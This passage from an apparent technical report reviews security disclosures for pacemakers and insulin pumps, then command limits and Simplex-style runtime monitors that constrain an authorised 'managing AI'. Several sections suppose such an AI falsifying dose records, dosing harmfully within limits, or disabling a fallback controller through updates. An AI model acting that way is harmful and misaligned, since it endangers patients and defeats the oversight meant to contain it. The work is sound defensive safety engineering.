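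Besides blocking strangers, the new firmware protected the pacemaker against repeated wake-up requests and further limited the commands it would accept by radio. The second change restricts Abbott as much as anyone else. Abbott could lift the restriction with another update, but a clinician would have to install it by holding a wand over each patient's chest, so the company could not quickly lift it for every patient.

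Abbott later settled its case against Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*. In April 2018, Abbott extended the firmware programme to defibrillators, more than 350,000 of which were implanted in patients, JD Supra reported.

### Medtronic's programmers and defibrillators

On 11 October 2018 the FDA issued a warning about two models of Medtronic programmer, the computer clinics use to adjust an implant's settings. The roughly 34,000 programmers could download their own software over the internet, but did not properly verify that they were connected to Medtronic's private network before downloading. An attacker could have exploited this to change what the programmers did to implants. Medtronic switched off the internet downloads and had its staff deliver updates by hand.

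Switching off a connection also restricts the company at the other end. While the downloads were off, no one at Medtronic could change a clinic's programmer remotely. But Medtronic could choose to lift the restriction, and the staff who brought updates by hand were still installing the company's software.

The next disclosure concerned the radio link between Medtronic's defibrillators and the equipment that reads and programs them. Medtronic (2019) acknowledged on 21 March that an unauthorised person within about six metres might gain access and possibly change settings. The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, reported that as many as 750,000 devices were affected. Medtronic argued that causing harm would require detailed knowledge of the devices, the radio link and the heart's electrical activity. The link was also active only for limited periods that an outsider would struggle to predict.

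Medtronic says that its new software reduced the time the radio is active and the number of ways to reach the device, and that each implant gets the software at the patient's next clinic visit. The shorter active time also gives an authorised sender fewer chances to act, but it can still send the same commands.

The first update arrived in January 2020, ten months after the disclosure, and the last in the spring of 2021. Medtronic's original list included 21 implant lines, but its update notices cover only 12. Patients with the other nine, mostly older lines, appear to have kept the original software.

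### BIOTRONIK's limit on remote commands

Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher, has had a pacemaker since about 2011. In mnemonic's *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers*, Moe explains that the research began as a hobby project, prompted by a worry that hackers could reach the implant through its internet connection. The research team bought used home monitors on eBay, and six master's students did much of the work.

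CISA's June 2020 advisory, *BIOTRONIK CardioMessenger II*, describes five weaknesses in a home monitor made by the German company BIOTRONIK. They include sending login details without encryption, failing to check identities at both ends of the connection, and storing passwords in a form that someone holding the monitor could recover. CISA does not give the number of devices affected. BIOTRONIK said it would not issue an update and would rely on other measures to reduce the risk. It also advised patients to keep good physical control of their monitors.

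BIOTRONIK had a good argument for refusing to update. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that its implants accept no remote commands. The home monitor can send data out, but no past or current model can change what the implant does, so even an attacker with full control of the monitor could not reprogram the heart device. Moe's team examined the company's evidence and agreed that harm to patients was very unlikely.

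This is the most useful case in the record for a designer worried about authorised controllers. The limit applies to any sender, including a criminal with a stolen password, BIOTRONIK's own servers, and any AI that might one day run on them. However, patients have to travel to a clinic for every change of setting. The limit also does not protect outgoing data, which the company's servers could still alter before a cardiologist reads it.

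### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Medtronic (2025) reported weaknesses in MyCareLink, the home monitor for its heart implants. An attacker would have to physically tamper with the monitor to exploit them, and Medtronic said that exploiting them would not directly harm a patient. The monitors update automatically when online, and the company released the last fixes on 7 May 2026. In the same notice, Medtronic mentioned unauthorised access to its own systems. Such a break-in can give an outsider a manufacturer's authority. Medtronic said the access was unrelated to the monitor's weaknesses.

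The second bulletin came after Medtronic let researchers at the DEF CON security conference attack a test version of its CareLink Network, the website where doctors view implant data. They found four weaknesses, which could have exposed user information and valid passwords. Medtronic fixed them on its servers in December 2025, and patients and doctors didn't have to do anything (Medtronic, 2025). This was far quicker than the two years Medtronic had needed for its defibrillators. The same server access would let an operator with bad intentions change the website for every doctor at once.

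Moe returned to pacemakers in 2026 with Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, this time to study their firmware. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) summarises their findings on the Evia DR-T pacemaker and the ICS 3000 programmer. The pacemaker had no authentication or authorisation for changes to its settings or firmware. The team demonstrated some attacks on the pacemaker, all from close range. BIOTRONIK distributed the programmer between 2001 and 2012. After an earlier student thesis on the same model, the company replied that later software had fixed the reported problems and added passwords. However, passwords on the programmer do not protect a pacemaker that accepts commands from any nearby device.

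These findings are compatible with the company's 2020 claim, which concerned commands sent from a distance. Together, they describe an implant that strictly limits where a command can come from but places almost no limit on who can send one at close range. For this kind of threat, that is better than a strict limit on who can send commands and a weak one on where they come from, as long as a firmware update cannot remove the limit on location.

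Brain-computer interfaces have no comparable history of recalls, so the evidence consists of risk analyses. Schroder and colleagues list seven possible consequences of a compromised interface, including stolen data, and judge that AI makes all seven worse. They treat four as unique to these devices: unwanted movement, unwanted brain stimulation, errors in artificial vision, and errors in synthesised speech. They also cite a 2020 survey in which seven other designs, some commercial and some experimental, had no encryption. Designers usually omit encryption because of the power it consumes.

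Their threat model centres on an average patient and a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker, though they recognise that someone might misuse a clinician's access to send unfiltered commands to the brain. To prevent this, they propose better logins, with separate permissions for viewing data and changing settings. Separate permissions are sensible for a clinician or an AI that only needs to view data, but they would not restrain a managing AI that adjusts stimulation, because it needs permission to change settings.

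Other proposals by Schroder and colleagues in the same analysis would do more, by letting patients block a login, remove a device they used to trust, and turn off the wireless connection. These controls would work against an operator as well as a stranger if the implant itself enforces them. But the suggested switch is a phone app, which the operator may well have written. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a newer review by Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), recommends that developers immediately adopt existing methods from computer and hardware security, while the first interfaces are going through clinical trials.

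### Would the fix matter if the sender were authorised?

Encryption and authentication let a harmful command through if it comes from the manufacturer's own server. A limit inside the device can still stop it, because the device applies the limit regardless of the sender.

| Remedy | Where it appears in the record | Does it matter if the sender is authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Abbott pacemakers; proposals for brain-computer interfaces | No |
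| Authentication | 2008 defibrillator study; Merlin@home; proposals for brain-computer interfaces | No |
| Keeping the home monitor in safe hands | MyCareLink; CardioMessenger II | No |
| Audible alert | 2008 defibrillator study | A little, if the patient reacts |
| Shorter radio window | Medtronic defibrillators | A little: fewer chances, same commands |
| Internet downloads switched off | Medtronic programmers | Partly: the manufacturer can switch them on again |
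| Dose ceiling in the pump | OneTouch Ping | Yes, unless the sender can raise it |
| Fewer commands accepted by radio | Abbott pacemakers | Yes, for the commands left out |
| No commands from a distance | BIOTRONIK implants | Yes, but not for the programmer in the clinic |
| Connection switch for the patient | Proposals for brain-computer interfaces | Yes, if the implant enforces it |

Most of the remedies that work against an authorised sender were meant to stop outsiders. Abbott shortened the list of radio commands to give outsiders less to attack, and Animas offered dose limits to wearers who worried about an attack by a stranger. No manufacturer in these cases described a limit as protection against the manufacturer itself.

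The way officials rate weaknesses may partly explain this. CISA's advisories use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 on which a weakness scores lower, other things being equal, if the attacker needs existing access. All nine weaknesses in the advisories on Merlin@home, the Abbott pacemakers and the CardioMessenger II are rated as requiring no existing access. A harmful command from an authorised controller would normally get no score, because the device is working as its makers specified. A manufacturer that sets its priorities by these scores will keep improving its authentication and may never add a dose ceiling.

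The limits in the table are also crude. They block whole channels or kinds of command, or cap a total, so a managing AI could still do harm while staying within them.

### What has actually hurt patients

No public report describes an attacker harming a patient through an implant or insulin pump. The FDA said it knew of no harm among the 465,000 pacemakers, according to the American Hospital Association's news service (AHA, 2017). Medtronic said the same of its defibrillators in 2019 and repeated it in every update until June 2021. BIOTRONIK reported no attacks or privacy breaches involving its home monitor. Manufacturers have an interest in making such statements, but no regulator or researcher has contradicted them.

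*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, 160 of them with publicly available attack code. Most were in hospital software, but a shortage of weaknesses still cannot explain why attacks on implants are rare. Few criminals have a reason to attack one person's implant when they can hold a hospital's records to ransom. This is less reassuring when the threat is an operator or a managing AI, since either could send a bad command without a criminal's motive.

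Ordinary faults, sometimes in the safeguards themselves, have harmed patients. Boston Scientific's Ingenio pacemakers have a Safety Mode meant to keep the heart beating when the main functions malfunction. According to *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025), a battery problem could trigger this mode, and the company said in 2023 that the mode might pause pacing for about 20 seconds. Three patients who depended on their pacemakers died. Mitra and colleagues also cite an analysis of FDA reports on devices that use machine learning, in which over 80% of the events involved missing or wrong input data. A device that can't handle a bad reading from a loose sensor will also fail to handle a false one from a hostile server.

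Doctors have good reasons to resist alarm. Fu, who has spent years criticising the security of these devices, said in 2016 that patients are "far safer with the device than without it." Thomas Crawford, the cardiologist in the Michigan group, said that home monitoring reduces several kinds of complication and that some studies have found fewer deaths. The FDA's safety notice on St. Jude, quoted by Healio (2017), made a similar point, that a connection can create weaknesses but can also make care safer and more efficient. A frightened patient who unplugs the monitor loses these benefits to avoid an attack that nobody has yet recorded.

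### The risk of updating an implant

A security update can injure the patient. During Abbott's three-minute procedure, the device runs in a back-up mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute, and a defibrillator cannot deliver a shock, so the programmer won't start the update if it detects a fast heart rhythm. Abbott's medical advisers suggested that patients who depend on pacing have the update where temporary pacing and a replacement device are available.

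Before the pacemaker update, Abbott used its experience with earlier firmware to estimate the risks. Sophos lists a 0.161% chance that the device would reload its old firmware, a 0.023% chance of lost settings and a 0.003% chance of complete failure. Across 465,000 pacemakers, a 0.003% chance would mean about 14 complete failures.

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports the results of about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators over two years. About 130 updates (0.032%) were followed by complications, which in most cases meant discomfort from the back-up pacing. About 28 patients had minor symptoms such as dizziness or breathlessness, about 16 needed more surgery, and about one had a major problem such as fainting. These figures come from the manufacturer and depend on doctors reporting complications, but they suggest that the update procedure is very safe.

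By September 2019, only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had the new firmware. Delaying an update can harm patients even without an attack. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) describes a woman whose defibrillator gave her unnecessary shocks, probably because she had missed the security update. Manufacturers often put several changes into one update. Abbott's 2018 defibrillator firmware, for example, also added a warning for rapid battery drain.

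A doctor can set out the choice as a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that an attack seriously harms this patient during the remaining life of the device, e the share of that risk the update removes, and u the chance that the update itself does serious harm. The update is worth having, on security grounds alone, if

p · e > u

If further surgery and major symptoms count as serious harm, the chance that the update causes serious harm (u) is about 0.0042%, or 1 in 24,000, based on Abbott's figures. If the update removed the whole risk of an attack, the chance of serious harm from an attack without the update (p) would have to exceed 1 in 24,000 to justify installing it. The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients because nobody knows p, and because u is higher for someone who can't survive a pause in pacing.

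The value of e depends on who the adversary is. Better authentication may remove most of the risk from an outside attacker, but it removes none of the risk from an authorised controller. A patient who accepted an authentication update to guard against the controller would therefore take on the risk of the procedure without any benefit. Limits on commands can reduce both risks, and if the manufacturer builds them in before surgery, the patient does not need a later update to add them.

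## Limiting what any command can do

The first safeguard against an authorised controller is a command limit, a fixed bound on what a command may make the device do. A small check sits between the managing AI and the actuator, which does the physical work (in an insulin pump, the motor that pushes out the insulin). The check compares a number in the command with the limit, then passes, trims or rejects the command. It applies to every sender, as the dose limits in the OneTouch Ping pump do.

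### Five kinds of limit

Hospitals already use command limits in pumps for patient-controlled analgesia, which have been sold since 1976 and give a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (Grass, 2005) describes the main settings. A press delivers a fixed dose and starts a lockout interval, during which further presses do nothing. Some pumps also limit the total dose over one or four hours. According to OpenAnesthesia, a teaching website, every such pump has a lock that lets only authorised staff program it, so the patient can request doses but cannot change the limits.

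A device managed by an AI needs two more limits, one that responds to the patient's condition and one that covers commands nobody planned for.

| Limit | Rule | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per command | No single dose, pulse or movement above a set size | Many permitted commands in quick succession |
| Minimum interval | No second command until a set time has passed | A steady stream of permitted commands |
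| Cumulative cap | No more than a set total in any window of time | A total that suits most patients but is too much for this one today |
| Rate-of-change lockout | No further push in one direction while a measurement is moving quickly towards danger | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Default block | No command missing from the device's list | Misuse of a listed command |

*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* describes a pain pump that adjusts its lockout interval, the minimum time between doses, according to the patient's pulse and blood oxygen. If either crosses a safety threshold, the pump pauses, then restarts with a longer interval. It can also shorten the interval while the readings are normal. A designer worried about a hostile controller would set a fixed lower limit on the interval, partly because false sensor readings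 could keep it short.

The designer also has to choose between trimming an excessive command and rejecting it. Trimming preserves some treatment, but a controller that requested 5 units and got 3 may plan the next dose as if all 5 had arrived, or request the other 2, so the pump has to report what it delivered. Rejection is easier to test and leaves a clearer sign of trouble, but the patient gets nothing. A sensible compromise is to trim excessive doses and reject excessive settings changes, since a partly applied settings change may make no medical sense.

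### A worked example

Take an invented drug and a pump that allows 1 unit per dose with a 10-minute lockout. Both limits look strict. With a dose cap d, a lockout L and a window of length W, the most that can get through is

d · W / L = 1 × 240 / 10 = 24 units in four hours

A four-hour cap of 12 units halves that. StatPearls, a clinical reference, notes that the one-hour and four-hour limits on pain pumps are usually lower than the total dose a patient could get by pressing the button at every opportunity; a limit above that total would have no effect.

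If the four-hour cap resets at fixed times, such as noon and 4 pm, the pump could deliver twelve doses between 2 pm and 3:50 pm and twelve more between 4 pm and 5:50 pm. That is 24 units in under four hours, without the cap blocking any dose. A rolling window prevents this because, at each request, the pump adds up everything it delivered in the previous four hours.

Even with a rolling window, the patient can receive the first 12 units within 1 hour 50 minutes and then get nothing until the four hours are up. A second cap of 4 units in any hour would spread those 12 units over two and a half hours.

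For a drug that wears off slowly, the designer can limit the amount still active in the body. If half of each dose wears off every two hours, the active amount is

A = Σ dᵢ · 2^(−tᵢ/2)

where dᵢ is the size of each past dose and tᵢ is the number of hours since the pump delivered it. Without the four-hour cap, A reaches about 13.4 units after the 24th dose. With the cap, it reaches about 8.9 units after the 12th. But when the next twelve doses begin four hours after the first, some of the earlier drug is still active, and A climbs to about 11.1. A direct limit on A prevents this build-up, because the pump delivers whichever is smaller, the request or the room left under the limit. In insulin pumps the active amount is called insulin on board. The calculation depends on an assumed rate of wearing off, so that rate needs as much protection as the limit itself.

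### Do cumulative caps earn their place?

Doctors disagree about the one-hour and four-hour limits. Grass reports that supporters believe the limits add safety. Critics reply that no data show this and that a patient who reaches the limit probably needs more pain relief. Pumps already refuse many requests. In *Postoperative Opioid-Free Multistep Opiranserin Infusion Versus Fentanyl Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, the logs for 26 patients show that the lockout alone blocked 103 of 308 requested doses.

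Critics of a cumulative cap have a reasonable case when the patient presses the button. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, explains that a drowsy patient tends to stop pressing, which is a basic safeguard against overdose. That safeguard fails when a nurse or relative presses the button for the patient. A managing AI is always in the same position, since it does not become drowsy when the patient does. The argument for a cumulative cap is therefore much stronger when an AI requests the doses.

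The evidence on lockout intervals is fairly weak. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* points out that the usual 6-minute interval permits a second dose before the first has its full effect, which takes 7 to 15 minutes. In theory a 10-minute interval would be safer, but earlier studies found that the interval made little or no difference. Grass describes a trial that compared three combinations of dose and interval in 75 patients, all with the same hourly maximum. Drug use, pain relief and side effects did not differ between the groups, though one patient in each of the two groups with larger doses needed a drug to reverse depressed breathing. These results fit the idea that the total dose matters more than the time between doses, but the trial was too small to settle it.

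A designer can use records of ordinary use to estimate how often a cap will block a needed dose. A year has 2,190 four-hour periods, so if legitimate use exceeds the cap in 1 period out of 1,000, the cap will block a needed dose about twice a year. At 1 in 100, it will block about 22 a year, and many wearers will look for a way to switch it off.

### Where to keep the running total

A cumulative cap requires an accurate record of past doses. If the managing AI keeps that record, it can get around the cap by falsifying the total. The same failure can happen by accident. Consumer Recalls USA's *Insulet Corporation recalls Omnipod DASH Insulin Management System (mg/dL configuration)* describes a handheld controller that slowed down after about two months of use. Its dose calculator then failed to subtract the correct amount of insulin on board before suggesting a dose.

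The pump should therefore keep the total itself, in memory that only the check can change, and base it on what the pump delivered and on the pump's own clock. The total has to survive a restart, a flat battery and pairing with a new phone. It also has to include doses from every source. The one-hour limit in *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, covers the patient's doses, the continuous background dose and any extra doses from a clinician. If a pump counted only the AI's doses, the AI could add them on top of a large manual dose.

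Disposable pumps complicate this, because a new one starts with an empty record. The old pump could pass its total directly to the new one, or the new pump could apply a lower cap for its first few hours.

Putting the check inside the pump does not make it independent of the AI. In one Medtronic system, the dosing algorithm is part of the pump's firmware, according to a device summary on the website Innolitics. If the check and the algorithm are in one program, a single fault or update can change both.

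US rules already require some of this protection in the pump itself. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that take commands from an outside controller. These pumps must keep operating safely when they receive data outside the bounds their manufacturer specifies, and must record all deliveries and commands. Under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), automated glucose controllers may command only pumps of this class, unless the agency accepts another type. One pump model may therefore work with several companies' controllers, and a limit built into the pump applies to all of them, including future ones.

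### Commands that nobody planned for

A device also needs a rule for commands that its designers did not foresee. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends designing devices to "deny by default", which means blocking whatever they do not expressly permit. The FDA's example is unauthorised connections, but an authorised controller could still connect. To restrain that controller, the designer has to apply the same rule to commands, permitting a short list and blocking the rest. The guidance also recommends requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, for operations where a false command could cause harm. The device could block an unlisted command until someone performs such an action.

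*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for internet-connected equipment built on this principle. Language-model agents propose defensive measures, and a fixed checker activates only measures from a catalogue of ten. The checker never activated a conflicting combination in workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions. The design assumes that nobody tampers with the checker or the catalogue, but an operator with update authority over an implant may be able to change both.

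Default blocking also delays legitimate changes. A useful new treatment may need a command that isn't on the list, and adding it to an implant's list could require a clinic visit. The delay is usually acceptable because the visit gives a clinician a chance to ask why the device needs the new command.

### An insulin controller with a safety layer

In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) placed a check of this kind between a language model and a simulated insulin pump. The July study trained two small open-weight models to imitate a controller that had learned dosing by trial and error. Each model reads a text summary of recent glucose, its trend and the insulin on board, and produces a dose and an explanation, but it cannot operate the pump directly.

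A fixed safety layer estimates the insulin on board and trims any dose that would take it above the patient's cap. The layer's rate-of-change lockout blocks everything except the background dose when glucose is low or nearly low (below 100 mg/dL, for example) and falling faster than about 2 mg/dL per minute. A separate check compares the requested dose with the model's explanation. If the model requests a large dose while its explanation describes falling glucose, the pump returns to a low background rate and alerts a person.

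The simulator contained ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, each with 100 randomised days of meals. "Time in range" is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A catastrophic event is a glucose level below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: catastrophic events | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: catastrophic events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
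| Clinical baseline, meals announced | 69.78% | 0.35% | 70.23% | 0.00% |
| Trial-and-error controller | 69.12% | 2.79% | 63.72% | 4.93% |
| Better of the two language models | 73.50% | 1.60% | 64.33% | 1.48% |

The 73.5% figure for adults is impressive for a system that had no warning of meals, but catastrophic events were about four and a half times as common as under the clinical baseline. The comparison favours the baseline, which was told of each meal 20 minutes ahead, with realistic errors in the carbohydrate count. Still, the safety layer did not prevent these events, even though every dose in this design passes through it. The layer can only reduce a dose, so it cannot help a patient who needs more insulin.

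Sarkar does not report how often the layer intervened or how the models performed without it, so the layer's contribution is unknown. In a note to the results table, Sarkar describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so it is unclear whether the figures came straight from simulator runs. Sarkar presents the study as a pre-clinical simulation, not as evidence that the system is ready for patients.

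The layer was also a defence against a language model's tendency to produce fluent but wrong answers. The check on explanations would catch a model's mistakes, but a hostile model could write an explanation that matched a harmful dose. The cap on active insulin would hold even against a hostile model, provided that the pump measures its own deliveries and the AI cannot change the patient's settings.

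### A gate for an AI-run laboratory

The most thorough public test of a command check comes from physics. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent run a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, which uses electric fields to hold charged particles and lasers to manipulate them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, built a full set of calibration routines from short prompts. It wrote its own control programs, and a bad one could have damaged the equipment.

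Every program has to pass a gate, which makes its decision without a language model. The gate screens the code for forbidden operations, then runs it in a simulation of the equipment and compares each simulated action with the limits for the device involved. It blocks any program that exceeds a limit and gives each program that passes a single-use permission tied to its exact contents. By design, it also blocks programs that use an undeclared device and refers them to a person.

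The design assumes an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text but has no hostile intent. Wang and colleagues then dropped that assumption and tested the gate on the control system of a second laboratory, at the University of Maryland. They ran 1,932 test scripts and about 250 further tests of internal parts, such as permission handling.

The gate rejected every intended action that exceeded a declared limit and passed all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. By the rule of three, the false rejection rate for similar scripts is probably below 3/631, or about 0.5%. This is strong evidence that a strict check does not have to obstruct routine work, although a laboratory's calibration scripts are probably more predictable than a patient's needs.

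The gate gave weaker protection when it lacked information. It did not reliably protect devices that the operator had not declared, and the simulation did not reproduce every feature of the real equipment. Wang and colleagues regard undeclared devices as the operator's responsibility. That is reasonable in a laboratory with a trusted operator, but when a patient's operator may be the adversary, someone else needs to declare the devices.

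The researchers plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. Most of the remaining mistakes would then be rejections of unfamiliar programs, which is safer than accepting harmful ones. An implant can go further and accept only a few simple commands with numbers in them from its managing AI, rather than programs. A command to deliver 2 units, for example, needs no code screening or simulation.

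Checking a whole program in advance also suits a laboratory better than a closed-loop device. The gate can verify only programs whose actions do not depend on measurements taken while they run. An insulin pump makes 288 dosing decisions a day, each based on the latest reading. Even if each reading had only two possible outcomes, there would be 2²⁸⁸ paths to check, so a closed-loop device has to check each command when it arrives.

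The researchers blocked the agent's access to the most hazardous equipment instead of relying on numerical limits. The gate rejects any program that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply and has no connection to the agent. Removing the connection is the strongest command limit in the design because it does not depend on a correctly set number or a complete simulation. It works only for functions that the AI does not need, so it cannot be used to protect an insulin pump's motor from the AI that controls the dosing.

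### Harm within the limits

A limit blocks the largest errors but lets smaller ones through. In 2023 Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, recalled an Android app that ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that an entry of ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20, so the dose could be 10 to 100 times too large. The pump would deliver that dose once the wearer confirmed it. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no reported deaths. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) concerns a fault in the iPhone app, which could enter a single digit twice, according to RecallCheck.

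The Omnipod 5 insulin pump was for people with type 1 diabetes aged two and over. Some adults need 20 units of insulin for a meal, so a cap shared by all users has to allow that dose, which leaves a toddler with almost no protection. A personal cap is much better. If a child's largest normal dose is 3 units and the cap is 4, a misplaced decimal point can add only 1 unit to that dose. But children grow and illness changes what a patient needs, so someone must be able to raise a personal cap.

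A hostile controller can do more harm within the limits than a typing error can, because it can choose when to act and continue for months. It can give a permitted dose at the wrong moment or keep the daily total slightly too high without reaching any limit. Tighter limits reduce the possible harm but also restrict treatment on days when the patient needs more, and no fixed limit avoids this conflict.

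Command limits also cannot prevent failures in the parts of a device that carry out commands. StatPearls describes rare "runaway" pain pumps, in which a mechanical fault delivers doses in the wrong amounts and at the wrong times. Checking commands does not prevent these doses because the pump delivers them without a command.

### Harm by withholding treatment

All the limits so far restrict action, so none can stop a controller from doing too little. This danger is well documented in insulin pumps. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* reports 18 cases of serious complications, including hospital admissions and ketoacidosis, after torn tubing let insulin leak. A managing AI could cause the same shortage by setting the dose too low. A user guide for the Omnipod 5, reproduced by FCC Report, warns that falsely low glucose readings can pause insulin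 long enough to cause ketoacidosis or death.

A safeguard can also cause this harm. Tandem's Mobi insulin pump could wrongly detect a motor fault and stop delivering insulin, and MedTech Dive reports that the company knew of four serious injuries. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* put the recall in the most serious category in November 2025. A command limit that blocks too much would do similar damage, though more slowly.

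One safeguard is a minimum level of treatment that no command can reduce. For a patient who depends on a pacemaker, that could be a minimum heart rate. A minimum is harder to set for insulin, because a pump needs to pause when the wearer's glucose is falling, and a fixed minimum dose would lower it further. The minimum would have to depend on the patient's condition, for example by allowing a long pause only while glucose stays low. When the managing AI withholds insulin for longer than allowed, another part of the pump has to calculate a dose.

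## Handing control to a local fallback

When a pump overrides its managing AI, something else has to set the dose. A fallback controller is a simple, checked controller inside the device that can take over from the AI. A runtime monitor tracks the device's operation and determines when to switch. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s.

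A runtime monitor compares a command with the patient's condition, whereas a command limit compares it with a fixed number. The monitor can therefore allow a large insulin dose after a meal and block a small one while glucose is falling.

### Two controllers and a monitor

Simplex began as a way to change factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a change that improved yield and quality. The plant never installed it, because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex pairs the new program with a simpler one that engineers already trust. Running copies of the new program on several computers and taking the majority result would not have helped, since every copy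 contains the same design errors. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies Simplex to a process that deposits thin films from a gas.

In each control cycle, the parts work as follows.

1. The main controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, a language model or a person, and nobody has to verify it.
2. The fallback controller works out its own command from the current measurements.
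3. The monitor predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce, and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the patient safe from there.
4. If it could, the main controller's command goes to the actuator. If not, the fallback controller's command does.
5. After a switch, the fallback controller stays in charge until the device meets a release condition.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) proposes rejecting any command that might lead to instability and accepting the rest. A monitor that follows this rule doesn't have to establish that a command is right for the patient, which a device usually cannot do. One of the paper's examples is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses the simpler control laws of the 747, which had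 been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

The guarantee does not depend on any assumptions about the main controller, which suits an implant whose operator may later replace the AI model. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. Phan (2019) applied the design to neural networks. In that version, the monitor switches to the fallback controller if the network's action could lead, within one time step, to a state from which the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

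The guarantee depends on the other parts. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller always runs on time, and it still works under every fault the designers considered. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the monitor and the fallback controller must both run in every control cycle. An authorised controller could undermine these conditions by replacing the fallback controller in an update, or by keeping the processor too busy to run it. One remedy in the 1995 report is to give the safety software higher priority on the processor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also isolates the safety monitor from the AI, although both run on the same chip.

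Sha and colleagues demonstrated an early version on an upright pendulum that software kept balanced. Audience members could insert any bug into the control program without making the pendulum's control worse. A version with three computers also withstood malicious changes by someone with full administrative rights on one of them, but an operator with update authority may have those rights on all three.

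### When the monitor has to switch

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule. The recoverable set, which is usually smaller, contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the patient in the safe set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing the two sets a common error. A monitor that treats every safe state as recoverable switches to the fallback too late.

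Take an invented pump wearer whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin and who is not eating. If G is the current glucose and A is the insulin still active, glucose will eventually fall to about G − 50A. The fallback controller can only pause delivery, so a state is recoverable if

G − 50·A ≥ 70

With a glucose reading of 180, the forecast is 130 if 1 unit of insulin is active and 30 if 3 units are active. The wearer feels well in both cases, but with 3 units active the pump can no longer prevent a dangerous low by itself. Preventing it requires carbohydrate or a pump that also carries glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

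The monitor must switch before the patient reaches the edge of the recoverable set, since the state keeps changing while the monitor measures, decides and acts. A common rule, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes, shrinks the recoverable set by a margin:

margin = fastest possible change × length of one time step

The states inside this smaller boundary form the trigger set, and the monitor hands control to the local fallback when the patient's state leaves that set. The time step in the formula should cover the whole delay, including the sensor's lag.

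Suppose the managing AI can deliver one more dose, up to a cap d, before the monitor can act, and that lag and error can make the reading too high by as much as e. The pump should then switch when

G − e − 50·(A + d) < 70

With 1 unit of insulin active, an error of 20 mg/dL and a cap of 0.5 units per command, the pump switches to the local fallback when glucose falls below 165 mg/dL, although the state is recoverable down to 120 mg/dL. Reducing the cap to 0.1 units lowers the switching point to 145 mg/dL. A tighter cap therefore lets the monitor leave the managing AI in control for longer.

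With a wide margin, the monitor will often interrupt a controller that was doing no harm. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these interruptions by calculating most of the recoverable set in advance, fitting it to current conditions, and choosing among several fallback controllers. On a mobile robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period. An insulin pump that decides every five minutes has ample time for such a check, but an implant's battery must also be able to power it.

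False alarms can lead people to turn a safeguard off. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's ground-collision system, which in May 2016 rolled the wings level and pulled up after a student pilot fainted in a turn. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third among their requirements. They aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which a crash could still be avoided, because pilots accepted intervention that late. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

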